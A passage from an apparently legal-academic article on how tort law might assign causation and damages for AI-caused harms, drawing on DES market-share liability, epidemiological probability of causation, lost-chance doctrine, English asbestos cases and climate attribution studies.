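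The ruling would help someone injured by an unaltered copy of an open model. A fault that the developer failed to test for is present in every exact copy, whoever runs it. The developer's lack of control at the time of the injury would not be decisive, because the developer had control when it decided what to test and whether to publish.

But a generic drug maker had to copy the label, whereas anyone who downloads a model is free to test it, correct it or make it worse, so the comparison weakens with each modification. *Novartis* also concerned a missing warning that a doctor might have acted on, while a warning in an open model's documentation would not have stopped the fraudster.

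Outside California, most courts that have considered the question have refused to hold brand-name companies liable for injuries from generic drugs. Massachusetts allowed such claims in 2018, but only for recklessness. Alabama's highest court accepted them, but the legislature then passed the law described earlier to stop them. A plaintiff relying on *Novartis* would be asking a court to extend to software a rule that most states reject for drugs. *Novartis* would not solve the identification problem either, because everyone in that case knew which company had written the label. The pensioner would still have to show whose weights the fraudster had copied.

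### The claim that another model would have done the same

Even if the pensioner proves which open model the fraudster used, its developer has another defence. Several other models could have written the script, so the fraudster would have used one of those if this one had been unavailable. She would have lost the same money, so under the ordinary but-for test the developer did not cause her loss.

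Interchangeability therefore helps her explain why nobody can trace the script and why a court might treat the suppliers as a group. But it also weakens her case on causation, because it makes it more likely that removing any one supplier would have changed nothing.

The law already imposes liability for some harms that would have happened anyway. In the standard example, two people carelessly start separate fires, which merge and burn down a house. Either fire alone would have destroyed it, so each person can argue that the house would have burned without them. Courts hold both liable. In a 1927 Wisconsin case, a railway had to pay for the damage after its fire merged with one of unknown origin.

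The exception does not quite fit the pensioner's case, because both fires reached the house, whereas a model that the fraudster never opened played no part in the fraud. When one cause does the damage and another would have done it, courts usually treat the first as the cause, though the second may still affect the damages. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric* (1932), a boy lost his balance on a bridge, grabbed a power company's wires and died of the shock. The New Hampshire Supreme Court held that if he would otherwise have fallen to his death, the company owed very little, because he had only moments left to live.

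By the same reasoning, a developer could argue that the pensioner's savings were already almost certain to be lost. The strength of that argument depends on what the fraudster would have used instead of the developer's model.

The defence that another model would have been used instead is circular if that model was also carelessly released, and Geistfeld's objection to careless companies blaming each other applies here. DES makers could have raised the same defence, because if one maker had stopped selling the drug, a pharmacist would probably have filled the prescription with another company's pills. None of the four courts that adopted a form of market-share liability excused a maker on that ground.

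The defence is much stronger if the fraudster would otherwise have used a carefully released model, a search engine or his own imagination. Similarly, the alternative in *Dillon* was a fall that was nobody's fault. If the pensioner would have suffered the same loss even if every AI developer had taken reasonable care, their carelessness did not cause it.

A court that applies the but-for test to each developer separately can also miss harm that the developers caused together. Suppose fraudsters use four carelessly released models to commit 100 frauds. If just one of the models had been safer, the fraudsters would have switched to another and still committed 95 of the frauds. If all four had been safer, they would have committed only 40, so the developers' carelessness together caused 60. Yet each developer on its own made a difference to only five, for a total of 20, and in any given fraud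 there is a 95 per cent chance that its carelessness made no difference.

A court applying a market-share rule could deal with this by treating the careless suppliers as one group when deciding whether the harm would have happened anyway. It would then divide the loss from 60 frauds, or $600,000, and a supplier with 40 per cent of the market would owe $240,000. Charging the group for all 100 frauds would repeat the mistake in the Beretta judgment. But no DES court had to treat the manufacturers as a group to establish causation, because it was enough that somebody's pill had caused the cancer. A court that did so for AI suppliers would be relaxing the proof of cause as well as the proof of identity.

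### Marginal risk

Policy researchers debate a similar question about marginal risk, the risk an open model adds beyond that already posed by hosted models or older technology. Stanford HAI called this the critical question in 2023 and described the evidence as quite limited. In August 2025, AI Frontiers still found little evidence that open models were materially increasing catastrophic risk, partly because even the best models gave criminals only a negligible advantage.

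That last point is now out of date for hacking. Ramakrishnan cites Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that one of its models had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic first gave the model only to selected organisations. Its co-founder Jack Clark predicted that open Chinese models would have the same abilities within 18 months. Nobel and colleagues cite an estimate from October 2025 that the best open models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average.

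These figures show how quickly dangerous abilities may become public, but they do not measure how many extra attacks result. That also depends on how well providers of hosted models prevent misuse. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that defeating some hosted models' safeguards had come to require longer and more sophisticated attacks, although it had found weaknesses in every system it tested. The better these safeguards become, the more an open model without them adds to the risk. Defenders can use open models to find and repair flaws, and Ramakrishnan considers the overall effect on cybersecurity an unresolved empirical question.

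The marginal risk of an open model that writes fraud scripts is probably much smaller, because people have always been able to write them. An open model may still let a fraudster produce thousands of scripts without a provider noticing. The pensioner would need evidence about that specific advantage, which a study of AI-assisted hacking would not provide.

Timing matters too. Suppose that on 1 March developer A publishes the first open model that can break into hospital networks, and on 1 June developer B publishes an equally capable one. If an amateur attacks a hospital with an open model in April, the model must be A's or a copy of it, and the attack probably could not have happened without A's release. A patient injured in the attack would have a fairly strong case both that A was the developer responsible for the model and that its release was a cause of the injury.

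By September, the attacker could have used either model. An injured patient might not know which one the attacker used, and each developer could argue that the other's model would have worked just as well. A market-share rule that treated the two developers as a group would overcome both problems, but only if both releases were careless. B has a good argument that its release was not careless, since A's model was already public and could never be withdrawn. The patient might then recover only A's share, or nothing if the court required that every developer in the group had done wrong.

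## Probabilistic causation and proportional damages

Market-share liability could help a hospital patient who knows that an AI-assisted attack injured her but not whose model the attacker used. It does not help the users of the health chatbot described earlier, who know which company developed the chatbot but cannot show that it put them in hospital.

Courts have faced this indeterminate plaintiff problem mostly in cases about radiation, drugs and asbestos. The best evidence in those cases usually describes groups of people, so judges have had to decide what it proves about an individual member.

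### From relative risk to the probability of causation

Relative risk (RR) is the risk of an injury among people exposed to something, divided by the risk among similar people without the exposure. If 100 of the chatbot's users would normally enter hospital in a year and 125 do, the relative risk is 1.25. The usual formula for the chance that the exposure caused any one case is:

**Probability of causation = (RR − 1) ÷ RR**

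With a relative risk of 1.25, the answer is 20 per cent, because 25 of the 125 admissions are extra. The table compares this case with a much larger rise, assuming each admission costs the patient $10,000.

| | Admissions rise from 100 to 125 | Admissions rise from 100 to 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Relative risk | 1.25 | 3 |
| Probability of causation | 20% | 67% |
| Loss the chatbot caused | $250,000 | $2 million |
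| Developer pays under the ordinary rule | $0 | $3 million |
| Developer pays under proportional liability | $250,000 | $2 million |

Under the ordinary rule, no patient in the first case receives damages, although the chatbot caused 25 of the admissions. In the second case, all 300 patients receive full damages, although the chatbot caused only 200 of the admissions. Proportional liability gives each patient $2,000 in the first case and about $6,667 in the second, so the total the developer pays matches the harm the chatbot caused in both cases.

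Under the ordinary rule, liability also jumps from nothing to full damages once the relative risk exceeds 2. With 200 admissions, the probability of causation is exactly 50 per cent and the developer owes nothing. One more admission raises the probability just above 50 per cent, and the developer owes $2.01 million. The rule therefore gives a developer near that threshold a huge incentive to prevent one or two injuries, but gives a developer whose chatbot causes 25 injuries no incentive to prevent them.

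Some American courts have used a doubling of risk as a test for causation. In *Cook v. United States* (1982), a case about a nerve disorder that followed swine flu vaccination, a federal court in California reasoned that a relative risk above 2 would satisfy the plaintiff's burden. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), where families blamed a morning sickness drug for birth defects, the Ninth Circuit made that threshold a requirement for plaintiffs who relied on statistics to prove cause. But in 2002 it reversed a judge who had required people living near the Hanford nuclear site to show that their radiation dose had doubled their risk.

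### When the formula misleads

A relative risk can come from a badly designed comparison. *Differential Etiology* (2021) gives the example of a man who hears that Floridians die at twice the rate of Alaskans and moves to Alaska to live longer. Applying the formula to that ratio would attribute half of Florida's deaths to living there, but Floridians die more often because they are older. This is confounding, in which a third factor produces a difference that looks like the effect of the exposure.

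It can also be unclear whether the distress or the chatbot use came first. If chatbot users attempt suicide more often than other people, the chatbot may be dangerous, or people already in distress may be turning to it because they have nobody else to talk to. Differences in recall can also bias the comparison. Mothers of children with birth defects tend to recall more of the medicines they took while pregnant than other mothers do, and the family of an injured user might likewise remember more about his chatbot use than other families would.

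*Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) showed that the formula can give a figure that is far too low, even when it is based on a perfect study. Its example is a group of soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear test. Over the next 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, when 18 would have done so without the test. The formula gives 6 in 24, or 25 per cent, which is correct if the radiation caused six new cancers and did not affect the other 18.

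But the radiation might instead have brought every case forward by five years. Without it, six of the 24 soldiers would still have been free of leukaemia at the end of the 20 years, and the other 18 would have fallen ill later than they did. The radiation would then have harmed all 24. A larger study would not show which explanation is correct, because both predict the same number of cases. Telling them apart would require knowing how radiation causes leukaemia.

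A chatbot could hasten injuries in the same way. Its bad advice might lead a patient to mix up his medicines in March when he would otherwise have done so in October. He would not be counted among the year's extra admissions.

The formula also misses harm that is offset by benefits to other people, which matters a lot for a product that gives both good and bad advice. Suppose the chatbot prevents 30 of the usual 100 admissions and causes 60 new ones. The total rises to 130 and the formula gives 23 per cent, but the chatbot caused 60 of the 130 admissions, or 46 per cent.

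Both effects make the true probability higher than the formula's figure. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking and lung cancer, therefore treats that figure as a lower bound if the study is sound and the plaintiff is typical of its participants. A relative risk below 2 does not show that causation is unlikely, and *Epidemiological evidence in proof of specific causation* argues that plaintiffs should not have to show a relative risk above 2. Greenland (1999), in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, complained that experts confused the formula's figure with the true probability so often that the mistake had entered court precedents and legislation.

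A plaintiff whose only evidence of causation is a low relative risk still loses, because she has the burden of proof. But a judge should not treat the low figure as proof that the defendant did not cause her harm.

An average can also hide differences between plaintiffs. Suppose the provider finds from its logs that the chatbot gave wrong doses for only one drug. Admissions involving that drug rose from 10 to 35, while the other 90 stayed the same. For each of the 35 patients who took it, there is now a 71 per cent chance that the chatbot was to blame, so they win under the ordinary rule, and the other 90 have no claim. The provider of a hosted chatbot may keep a record of exactly what it told each person, and no chemical maker could keep a comparable record. The indeterminate plaintiff problem should therefore be smaller for chatbots than for radiation, at least where the provider kept its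 logs.

### Injuries that need two causes

The percentages of harm attributed to different causes can add up to more than 100. Consider 100 workers with lung cancer who all smoked and breathed asbestos. Suppose 10 would have developed cancer without either exposure, 10 developed it because of asbestos alone, 30 because of smoking alone, and 50 only because of the combination. Asbestos was a cause of 60 cancers and smoking a cause of 80. If the asbestos company paid 60 per cent of each worker's loss and the tobacco company paid 80 per cent, every worker would receive 140 per cent of their loss.

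Greenland and Robins propose splitting the 50 shared cases, but they regard the split as a legal question that science cannot answer. When they wrote, courts usually made the asbestos company pay in full. *Individual causal attribution in occupational disease claims* suggests the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each factor adds over every possible order of adding the factors. When two causes are both necessary, it gives half to each.

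The same question will arise when a chatbot harms someone who was already ill. In *Raine*, OpenAI pointed to the teenager's existing mental illness. If a chatbot is dangerous mainly to people with such an illness, the illness and the chatbot can both be but-for causes of a death, so evidence of the illness does not clear the developer.

### Rosenberg's argument for paying by probability

Rosenberg (1984) made the best-known argument for proportional liability in *The Causal Connection in Mass Exposure Cases*. He argued that tort law failed people injured by products such as DES and asbestos because the preponderance standard often made causation impossible to prove, and because bringing cases one at a time cost too much to attract lawyers. He proposed that manufacturers pay for the proportion of all injuries attributable to their products, and that courts hear the claims together as class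 actions.

The two proposals depend on each other. Each of the 125 chatbot patients has a claim worth $2,000, and a good epidemiological study might cost $150,000. No patient would pay for the study alone, but their combined claims of $250,000 might just make it worthwhile. Rosenberg also suggested scheduling damages, so that a court could award people in the same category a fixed amount without holding a trial for each.

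Proportional damages compensate patients crudely. The 25 patients whom the chatbot injured receive a fifth of what they lost, and 100 others receive $2,000 each for injuries it did not cause. In a later article, *Individual Justice and Collectivizing Risk-Based Claims in Mass-Exposure Cases*, Rosenberg himself called deterrence the strongest, and perhaps the only, justification for claims based on risk. The developer pays $250,000 for $250,000 of harm, so it has the right incentive to prevent that harm, whoever receives the money.

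Gifford (2006) objects that scholars who wanted to drop individual causation drew on workers' compensation but ignored the limits that made it workable. Workers' compensation schemes also dispense with proof of fault and individual cause, but legislatures set rules for who could claim and who had to pay. Courts added no such limits when they relaxed causation in tort law.

This is a fair criticism of an open-ended rule. If admissions rose from 10,000 to 10,100, each patient would have a claim for about 1 per cent of her loss, or $100, and a small error in the expected number could account for the whole rise. A court could reduce the problem by requiring a minimum relative risk, or a study precise enough to rule out the possibility of no effect. Either limit would leave some real harm uncompensated, but that seems reasonable, because without a limit companies would face suits over risks too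 small to measure.

### When neither the defendant nor the plaintiff is certain

Judge Weinstein, who had decided the blasting-cap case, faced both kinds of uncertainty in *In Re Agent Orange Product Liability Litigation* (1984). Several chemical companies had supplied the herbicide that American forces sprayed in Vietnam, and no veteran could tell whose product had reached him. Even if veterans as a group had a higher rate of some illness than other people, no individual could show that the herbicide had caused his. The companies settled for $180 million, and the court distributed much of the money to disabled veterans and bereaved families without requiring proof of causation.

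In an AI version of the problem, the patients used an app that passed their questions to several companies' models and kept no record of which model answered. Admissions rose from 100 to 125, so there was a 20 per cent chance that the app caused any given admission. If all the models were equally risky, a developer that supplied 30 per cent of the answers would owe 30 per cent of that 20 per cent, or 6 per cent of each claim. It would pay $600 to each of the 125 patients and $75,000 in total, which equals 30 per cent of the harm from the 25 extra admissions.

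Errors in estimating the probability of causation and the developer's share also compound. If the evidence shows only that the probability lies between 10 and 30 per cent and the share between 20 and 40 per cent, the developer could owe from 2 to 12 per cent of each claim.

### Lost chances in medicine

Courts already award something like proportional damages in one area, medical malpractice. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), doctors diagnosed a patient's lung cancer late, which reduced his chance of surviving five years from 39 to 25 per cent. He would probably have died even with a prompt diagnosis, so under the ordinary test the delay did not cause his death. Washington's highest court let the claim proceed anyway.

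Many American states now treat a lost chance as an injury in itself. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a Massachusetts jury found that a man with stomach cancer had a 37.5 per cent chance of survival when his doctor was first negligent. It valued the death at $875,000, and the family received 37.5 per cent of that, or $328,125.

English law has refused to award damages for a lost chance of recovery in medical negligence cases. In *Hotson v East Berkshire* (1987), the House of Lords, then the highest court, rejected an award of 25 per cent of full damages to a boy with a hip injury. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), it held by three votes to two that a cancer patient was not entitled to damages for a fall in his chance of recovery from 42 to 25 per cent.

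The American calculation differs slightly from the formula for the probability of causation. Courts generally subtract the patient's later chance of survival from the earlier one, which in a case like *Herskovits* gives 14 per cent of the full damages. But of 100 such patients, 61 would die with prompt treatment and 75 die after the delay, so the delay caused 14 of the 75 deaths, or about 19 per cent. If only the families of the dead sue, awards of 14 per cent each add up to less than the full damages for 14 deaths. The total is correct only if the survivors are also paid for the chance they lost.

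A bigger distortion arises because courts use lost chance only to help plaintiffs who fall short of 50 per cent. If 100 patients lose a 40 per cent chance of survival through negligence, another 100 lose a 60 per cent chance, and all 200 die, the negligence caused 100 of the deaths. The first group receives 40 per cent of full damages and the second receives full damages, so the doctors pay for 140 deaths. Proportional liability avoids this by reducing damages for the stronger claims as well.

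The Massachusetts court limited its decision to medical malpractice, reasoning that doctors undertake to improve a patient's chances and that medicine has good survival figures for many illnesses. A health chatbot that wrongly tells a user to ignore a lump would fit this reasoning quite well, because a court could use the same figures to estimate how much the delay reduced the user's chance of survival. The developer would probably reply that it never took the user on as a patient, but that reply is less persuasive if the company advertised the chatbot as a source of medical advice.

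### The English asbestos cases

The House of Lords refused to award damages for lost chances, but it had already relaxed the rules on causation for mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), several employers had carelessly exposed workers to asbestos dust, and doctors could not determine which exposure had triggered the disease. Under the ordinary rules, workers who could have won against a single careless employer would lose because each employer could blame the others. The court held that a careless employer was liable if it had materially increased the worker's risk of the disease.

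*Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002) left open how much each employer owed. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords held that liability was several and proportional to the share of the risk each employer had created. An employer responsible for 30 per cent of the exposure owed 30 per cent of the damages, and the worker's family bore the shares of bankrupt employers.

Parliament reversed this within three months. The Compensation Act 2006 made the responsible employers jointly and severally liable, though only for mesothelioma.

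*Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011) shows the problem with combining an easy test of causation with full damages. Enid Costello had breathed small amounts of asbestos while working for a maker of steel drums, mostly in an office, as well as the traces found in ordinary town air. The trial judge found that the factory had increased her risk by 18 per cent. That is a relative risk of 1.18, so the probability that the factory caused her illness was about 15 per cent. The Supreme Court still upheld full liability, although Lord Brown warned that the law "tampers with the 'but for' test of causation at its peril". Across 100 such cases, the employer would pay for 100 deaths after causing about 15.

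Courts can still award proportional damages for other diseases. *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks* (2016) concerned a man who had died of lung cancer after ten employers exposed him to asbestos. Six of them, together responsible for 35.2 per cent of the exposure, were defendants. The parties agreed that asbestos had caused the cancer, and the Court of Appeal made each defendant pay only for its own share of the exposure. The court treated what had caused the cancer and who had caused it as separate questions. It was willing to use group statistics to decide what the cause was, and *Fairchild* to decide who was responsible.

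English judges might accept that approach for the pensioner if it were certain that a model wrote the fraud script, since the four suppliers created much the same kind of risk. They would be less likely to accept it for the health chatbot's users. In *Wilsher v Essex* (1988), a premature baby lost his sight after a hospital gave him too much oxygen, but four other conditions could also have blinded him. The House of Lords would not treat the oxygen as the cause merely because it had added to the risk. People also take medicines wrongly for several quite different reasons.

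### Verdicts on bare statistics

In 1941 a bus forced Betty Smith's car off a road in Massachusetts. Only one company had a licence to run buses on that road, but in *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945) the state's highest court held that this was not enough to prove the bus belonged to the company. Many judges are similarly reluctant to decide a case on probability alone.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave the problem its best-known form. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, of whom 499 paid and the rest climbed over the fence. Nobody issued tickets. There is a 50.1 per cent chance that any given spectator did not pay, so the organiser could sue all 1,000 and win every case, even though 499 of them owe nothing.

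One explanation of the problem is that the statistic would be the same whether or not this spectator had paid. Similarly, a supplier with 60 per cent of the market would have that share whether or not its model wrote the pensioner's script. A watermark is better evidence because it would probably be absent if another model had written the script.

A common and correct reply is that all evidence is statistical in the end. Eyewitnesses are worth believing only because they are right often enough, and the case for relying on a watermark rests on published error rates. But this does not explain why relying on an eyewitness who is right 60 per cent of the time seems fairer than relying on a 60 per cent market share.

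A more practical reply is that refusing a bare percentage makes the plaintiff look for a log or a witness, which she has no reason to do if the percentage is enough. This argument does not apply when no better evidence can exist, as with most cancers caused by radiation. A court could therefore require the chatbot patients to obtain the provider's logs first, and consider the statistics only if the logs do not settle the question.

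The objection is also much weaker against proportional damages for an indeterminate plaintiff. Admissions would have risen by 25 per cent whether or not any particular patient was among the 25 whom the chatbot injured, but they would not have risen if the developer's chatbot had injured no one. The developer is the defendant in all 125 claims, so its overpayments to some patients offset its underpayments to others. Each of the rodeo's spectators is sued only once. If every spectator had to pay 50.1 per cent of the ticket price, the organiser would receive the right total, but the 499 honest spectators would be paying again for something they had already bought.

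### Where the numbers could come from for AI

Sound population studies of serious injuries from chatbots seem to be lacking. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is more than a million people, but without a comparison group, the estimate cannot show whether ChatGPT made anyone's distress worse.

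Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people for four weeks. Those who used a chatbot more each day reported more loneliness and emotional dependence. The researchers randomly assigned people to different types of chatbot and conversation, but participants chose how much to use them, so lonely people may have used them more. The study also had no group without a chatbot. It is a useful warning sign, but a court could not calculate a relative risk of injury from it.

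Companies could produce much better estimates of the harm their products cause than outside researchers can. Software firms often release a new version to a random selection of users first and compare them with everyone else. If a developer did this with a health chatbot and could find out which users were later admitted to hospital, the comparison would avoid most of the confounding that affects outside studies.

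For deliberate misuse, the nearest equivalent is a randomised trial of how much a model helps people carry out a dangerous task. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices attempt tasks involved in building a virus in a real laboratory. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it, and the difference was not significant.

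So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a substantial effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. In the formula, 1.4 gives a probability of 29 per cent and 2.62 gives 62 per cent, while 0.74 would mean that AI made success less likely. The trial is therefore compatible both with a claim that comfortably succeeds and with one that has no basis. It also tested models from mid-2025, which more capable ones have since replaced.

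The choice of comparison can matter even more than the size of the trial. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent test emails to 101 people. Of those who received personalised emails written by AI, 54 per cent clicked a link, compared with 12 per cent for generic phishing emails. That is a relative risk of 4.5 and a probability of causation of 78 per cent. But emails written by human experts also had a 54 per cent click rate, so the AI added nothing against that baseline. The pensioner's claim would depend on whether her fraudster could have written a good script himself or hired someone who could.

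### Proving harm to a group

Some AI harms may be visible only across a group of people. In *Newman v. Google*, Black video makers alleged that YouTube's software discriminated against their work. A federal judge found the general idea plausible but dismissed the case in 2023 because the allegations did not come close to showing such discrimination. The plaintiffs had by then made six attempts to plead their case properly.

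Even if the group had proved that the software rejected its videos 20 per cent more often than similar videos by other people, it could not have shown which rejections were due to bias. About one rejection in six would have been due to bias, but running the videos through an unbiased system would not fully identify those rejections, because two equally fair systems can disagree about the same video.

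Rerunning a model is more informative when the allegation is that a developer skipped a particular safeguard. An expert could put a patient's question 1,000 times each to the released chatbot and to a version with the safeguard. Suppose the released version gives dangerous advice 200 times and the safer one 50 times. The relative risk is 4, so there is at least a 75 per cent chance that the safeguard would have prevented the bad answer. If the two versions' mistakes are unrelated, the chance is 95 per cent, because the safer version avoids the mistake in 950 runs out of 1,000. Greenland and Robins found the same gap between a minimum and the true figure with leukaemia, but here either figure satisfies the preponderance standard on that point. Unlike a worker's exposure to asbestos, a chatbot's answer can be rerun, but only if the developer has kept the old model and the parties agree on what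 the safer version would have looked like.

Hearing the claims together would not by itself solve the problem of proof. A developer's decision to skip a test affects all its users alike, which favours a class action, but the developer will argue against one because each user had a different conversation. The US Supreme Court has also been wary of statistics in class actions. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), it refused to let a court calculate back pay for a large class of women by extrapolating from a sample. It allowed a sample in *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), but partly because each worker could have relied on it in an individual suit. A patient with a 20 per cent probability of causation would lose an individual suit, so the 125 patients would need a change in the law of causation as well as a class action.

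Proportional liability might also discourage companies from producing the risk estimates it depends on. Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of lawsuits already gives AI developers a reason not to investigate their products' risks, since a study can give a plaintiff evidence of causation and show that the company knew of the danger. A developer that found a relative risk of 1.25 could use the study in its defence under the ordinary rule, but under proportional liability the same study would make it liable for $250,000.

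Courts have a partial answer in *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), in which a father and son drowned in a motel pool with no lifeguard. A lifeguard might have saved them and would have witnessed what happened, so California's highest court required the motel to prove that its carelessness had not caused the deaths. If a developer failed to run a study that a reasonable company would have run, a judge could likewise make it prove that its chatbot did not cause the rise in admissions.

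## Climate attribution and liability for a share of a combined harm

Proportional liability suits the health chatbot case because the chatbot put some patients in hospital and did nothing to the others. The doctor's case is different because false posts from dozens of models combined to cause the collapse of the practice, and no single model's posts were decisive.

People who sue over climate change face the same difficulty, and scientists have tried to help them by estimating how much of a particular loss each company's emissions caused. In this work, called attribution, researchers assign emissions to companies and then estimate how the resulting warming changed an event or a loss.

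### Assigning emissions to companies

In 2014 the researcher Richard Heede traced emissions to the "carbon majors", the largest producers of fossil fuels and cement. He multiplied each producer's recorded output of coal, oil, gas and cement by standard figures for the carbon dioxide and methane that each product releases. This works because a tonne of a given fuel releases about the same amount of carbon dioxide wherever it burns.

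The data now cover 180 producers and go back to 1854. Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors*, calculate that these producers account for 75 per cent of the carbon dioxide emitted from fossil fuels and cement since 1850, and 57 per cent of all the carbon dioxide people have emitted in that time. The 14 largest account for 30 per cent of that total and the other 166 for 27 per cent. The true figures are probably higher because some production went unreported.

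The largest producer on the list is the former Soviet Union, which nobody can sue. If each producer owed only its own share, climate plaintiffs would bear the Soviet share of the loss, as DES plaintiffs bore the share of a manufacturer that no longer existed.

The data also depend on a choice about who is responsible for emissions. They assign the emissions from a barrel of oil to the company that produced it, although a driver or an airline burned it. If one court held a coal mine liable for the emissions from a tonne of coal and another held the power station that burned it liable, plaintiffs would collect twice for the same emissions. Courts would have to make a similar choice between the developer and the deployer of an AI model.

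### Removing one company from the simulation

*Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability* (Callahan and Mankin, 2025) is the most ambitious attempt to connect a company's emissions to a sum of money. Callahan and Mankin estimate how much richer the world would have been without the extreme heat caused by one company's emissions.

They run a simple climate model called FaIR with all historical emissions, then again with one company's carbon dioxide and methane removed. The difference between the two runs is that company's contribution to global warming. They repeat this 1,001 times with different plausible settings, because scientists are unsure how strongly the climate responds to emissions. By this method, Chevron caused about 0.025°C of the just over 1°C of warming that had occurred by 2020.

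The next step is to link global warming to local heat, which they measure by the temperature of the five hottest days of each year. They use 80 runs of more detailed climate models to estimate how much those days warm in each state or province for each degree of global warming. ExxonMobil's emissions raised the temperature of those days by an average of 0.036°C between 1991 and 2020.

They then estimated the income lost to heat by comparing regional economic growth in years with hotter and milder extremes, using data from 1979 to 2016. Warm tropical regions lost more than one percentage point of growth for each extra degree, while cool regions lost little or gained. Economies tend to recover within about three years of a heatwave, so they did not treat the losses as permanent.

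Finally, they compare incomes in the real world with incomes in the simulated one. They do this 10,000 times, drawing different values each time for every uncertain step.

The study's central estimate of the loss attributed to all 111 companies is $28 trillion between 1991 and 2020, with a 90 per cent range of $12 trillion to $49 trillion. Chevron's share is $1.98 trillion, with a range of $0.79 trillion to $3.57 trillion. For each of the five largest emitters, even the 99 per cent range excludes zero.

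A plaintiff usually sues over one event, for which the estimates are less certain. These are the figures for Chevron's contribution to four heatwaves.

| Heatwave | Estimated loss from Chevron's emissions | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| India, 1998 | $1.9 billion | $0.31 billion to $4.68 billion |
| France, 2003 | $3.0 billion | $0.05 billion to $7.05 billion |
| Russia, 2010 | $2.8 billion | a gain of $0.99 billion to a loss of $7.69 billion |
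| United States, 2012 | $28.8 billion | $4 billion to $61 billion |

The Russian range includes a small gain, but this need not defeat a claim. Scientists often want 95 per cent confidence before they accept a result, whereas a civil court requires only that something be more likely than not. Chevron's emissions probably did add to Russia's losses. The amount would be harder to settle, since the upper end of the range is nearly three times the central estimate.

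### What the simulation leaves out

The relationship between heat and growth is an average over many regions and years, and Callahan and Mankin accept that any single region or year will differ somewhat from it. A county with plenty of air conditioning might lose much less in a heatwave than the average implies, and it would need local evidence to prove its own loss. Many of the poorest regions have no continuous income records, so the researchers estimated their incomes from national figures and satellite measurements of nighttime light.

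The method also covers only heat. According to Dartmouth's *Science lays out framework to assess climate liability of fossil fuel majors*, people in western North Carolina, where Hurricane Helene caused more than $50 billion of damage in 2024, could not easily apply it to their losses. They would need a different model of the hazard and the damage it causes.

The losses attributed to a company also depend on the year from which emissions are counted. A company responsible for 5 per cent of emissions since 1850 caused $4.2 trillion in losses. The figure falls to $3.3 trillion if the count starts in 1977, when ExxonMobil's scientists first made an accurate projection of global warming, and to $2.5 trillion if it starts in 1990, around the time scientists reached a consensus. The choice of date depends on when a company should have known that its emissions were harmful, which cannot be settled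 by simulation.

The simulation also removes a company's emissions without accounting for what would have replaced them. If Chevron had never sold oil, other companies would have sold more, much as another supplier might have provided the pensioner's fraud script. Callahan and Mankin leave open whether their hypothetical Chevron produced no fuel or produced it and removed the carbon. They also leave out the economic benefits of fossil fuels, which they say the companies have already been paid for.

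These are serious limits on the dollar figures, but they matter less to the basic claim that each large emitter made the world's heat losses somewhat worse. That claim follows from fairly simple physics.

Even a perfect simulation would satisfy the but-for test only for certain kinds of harm. Suppose 400 emitters each add one millimetre to a flood, which reaches 3.2 metres and pours over a 3-metre wall into a house. Without warming, the water would have reached 2.8 metres and the house would have stayed dry. Removing any one emitter would have lowered the water only to 3.199 metres, and the house would still have flooded.

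Callahan and Mankin avoid this problem by measuring a loss that grows steadily with heat. They find that global losses rise almost linearly, by about $834 billion for each additional percentage point of historical emissions. Each company's emissions are therefore a but-for cause of part of the loss, and the parts add up to roughly the total. The owner of the flooded house cannot divide the loss among the companies in this way.

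### The heatwave study and its enormous multipliers

Quilcaille and colleagues studied 226 heatwaves from 2000 to 2023, listed in an international disaster database, and kept the 213 that passed their statistical checks. They compared how likely each one was in the climate of its time with how likely it would have been in the climate of 1850 to 1900. Warming had made all 213 hotter and more likely. It had made the typical heatwave of the 2000s about 20 times more likely, and the typical heatwave of the 2010s about 200 times more likely.

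They then removed each producer's emissions from a climate model, as Callahan and Mankin did. Of the 1.30°C of warming by 2023, the 180 carbon majors caused 0.67°C, and the 14 largest caused 0.33°C. The carbon majors also accounted for about half the extra heat in the heatwaves.

The study found that emissions from Elgaugol, a coal company and the smallest of the 180 emitters, were alone enough to make 16 heatwaves at least 10,000 times more likely. A lawyer who put that number into the formula for the probability of causation would get almost 100 per cent, and could get a similar result for many other producers.

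The multiplier is so large because the starting chance was so small. Suppose a heatwave had a one in a billion chance of happening in any year before industrialisation and has a one in 50 chance now. A company that caused a thousandth of the increase raised the annual chance by about one in 50,000. That is 20,000 times the original chance but a thousandth of the present one, and the thousandth is the relevant figure for dividing damages.

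Dividing a probability among companies is also harder than dividing a temperature. Suppose two companies each cause half of the warming. The yearly chance of a heatwave is 0.01 per cent without them, 0.1 per cent with either one and 1 per cent with both. Removing company A cuts the chance from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, so A seems responsible for 90 per cent of the risk, and the same calculation gives 90 per cent for B. But adding A to a world with neither company raises the chance by only 0.09 percentage points, which is 9 per cent of the risk with both.

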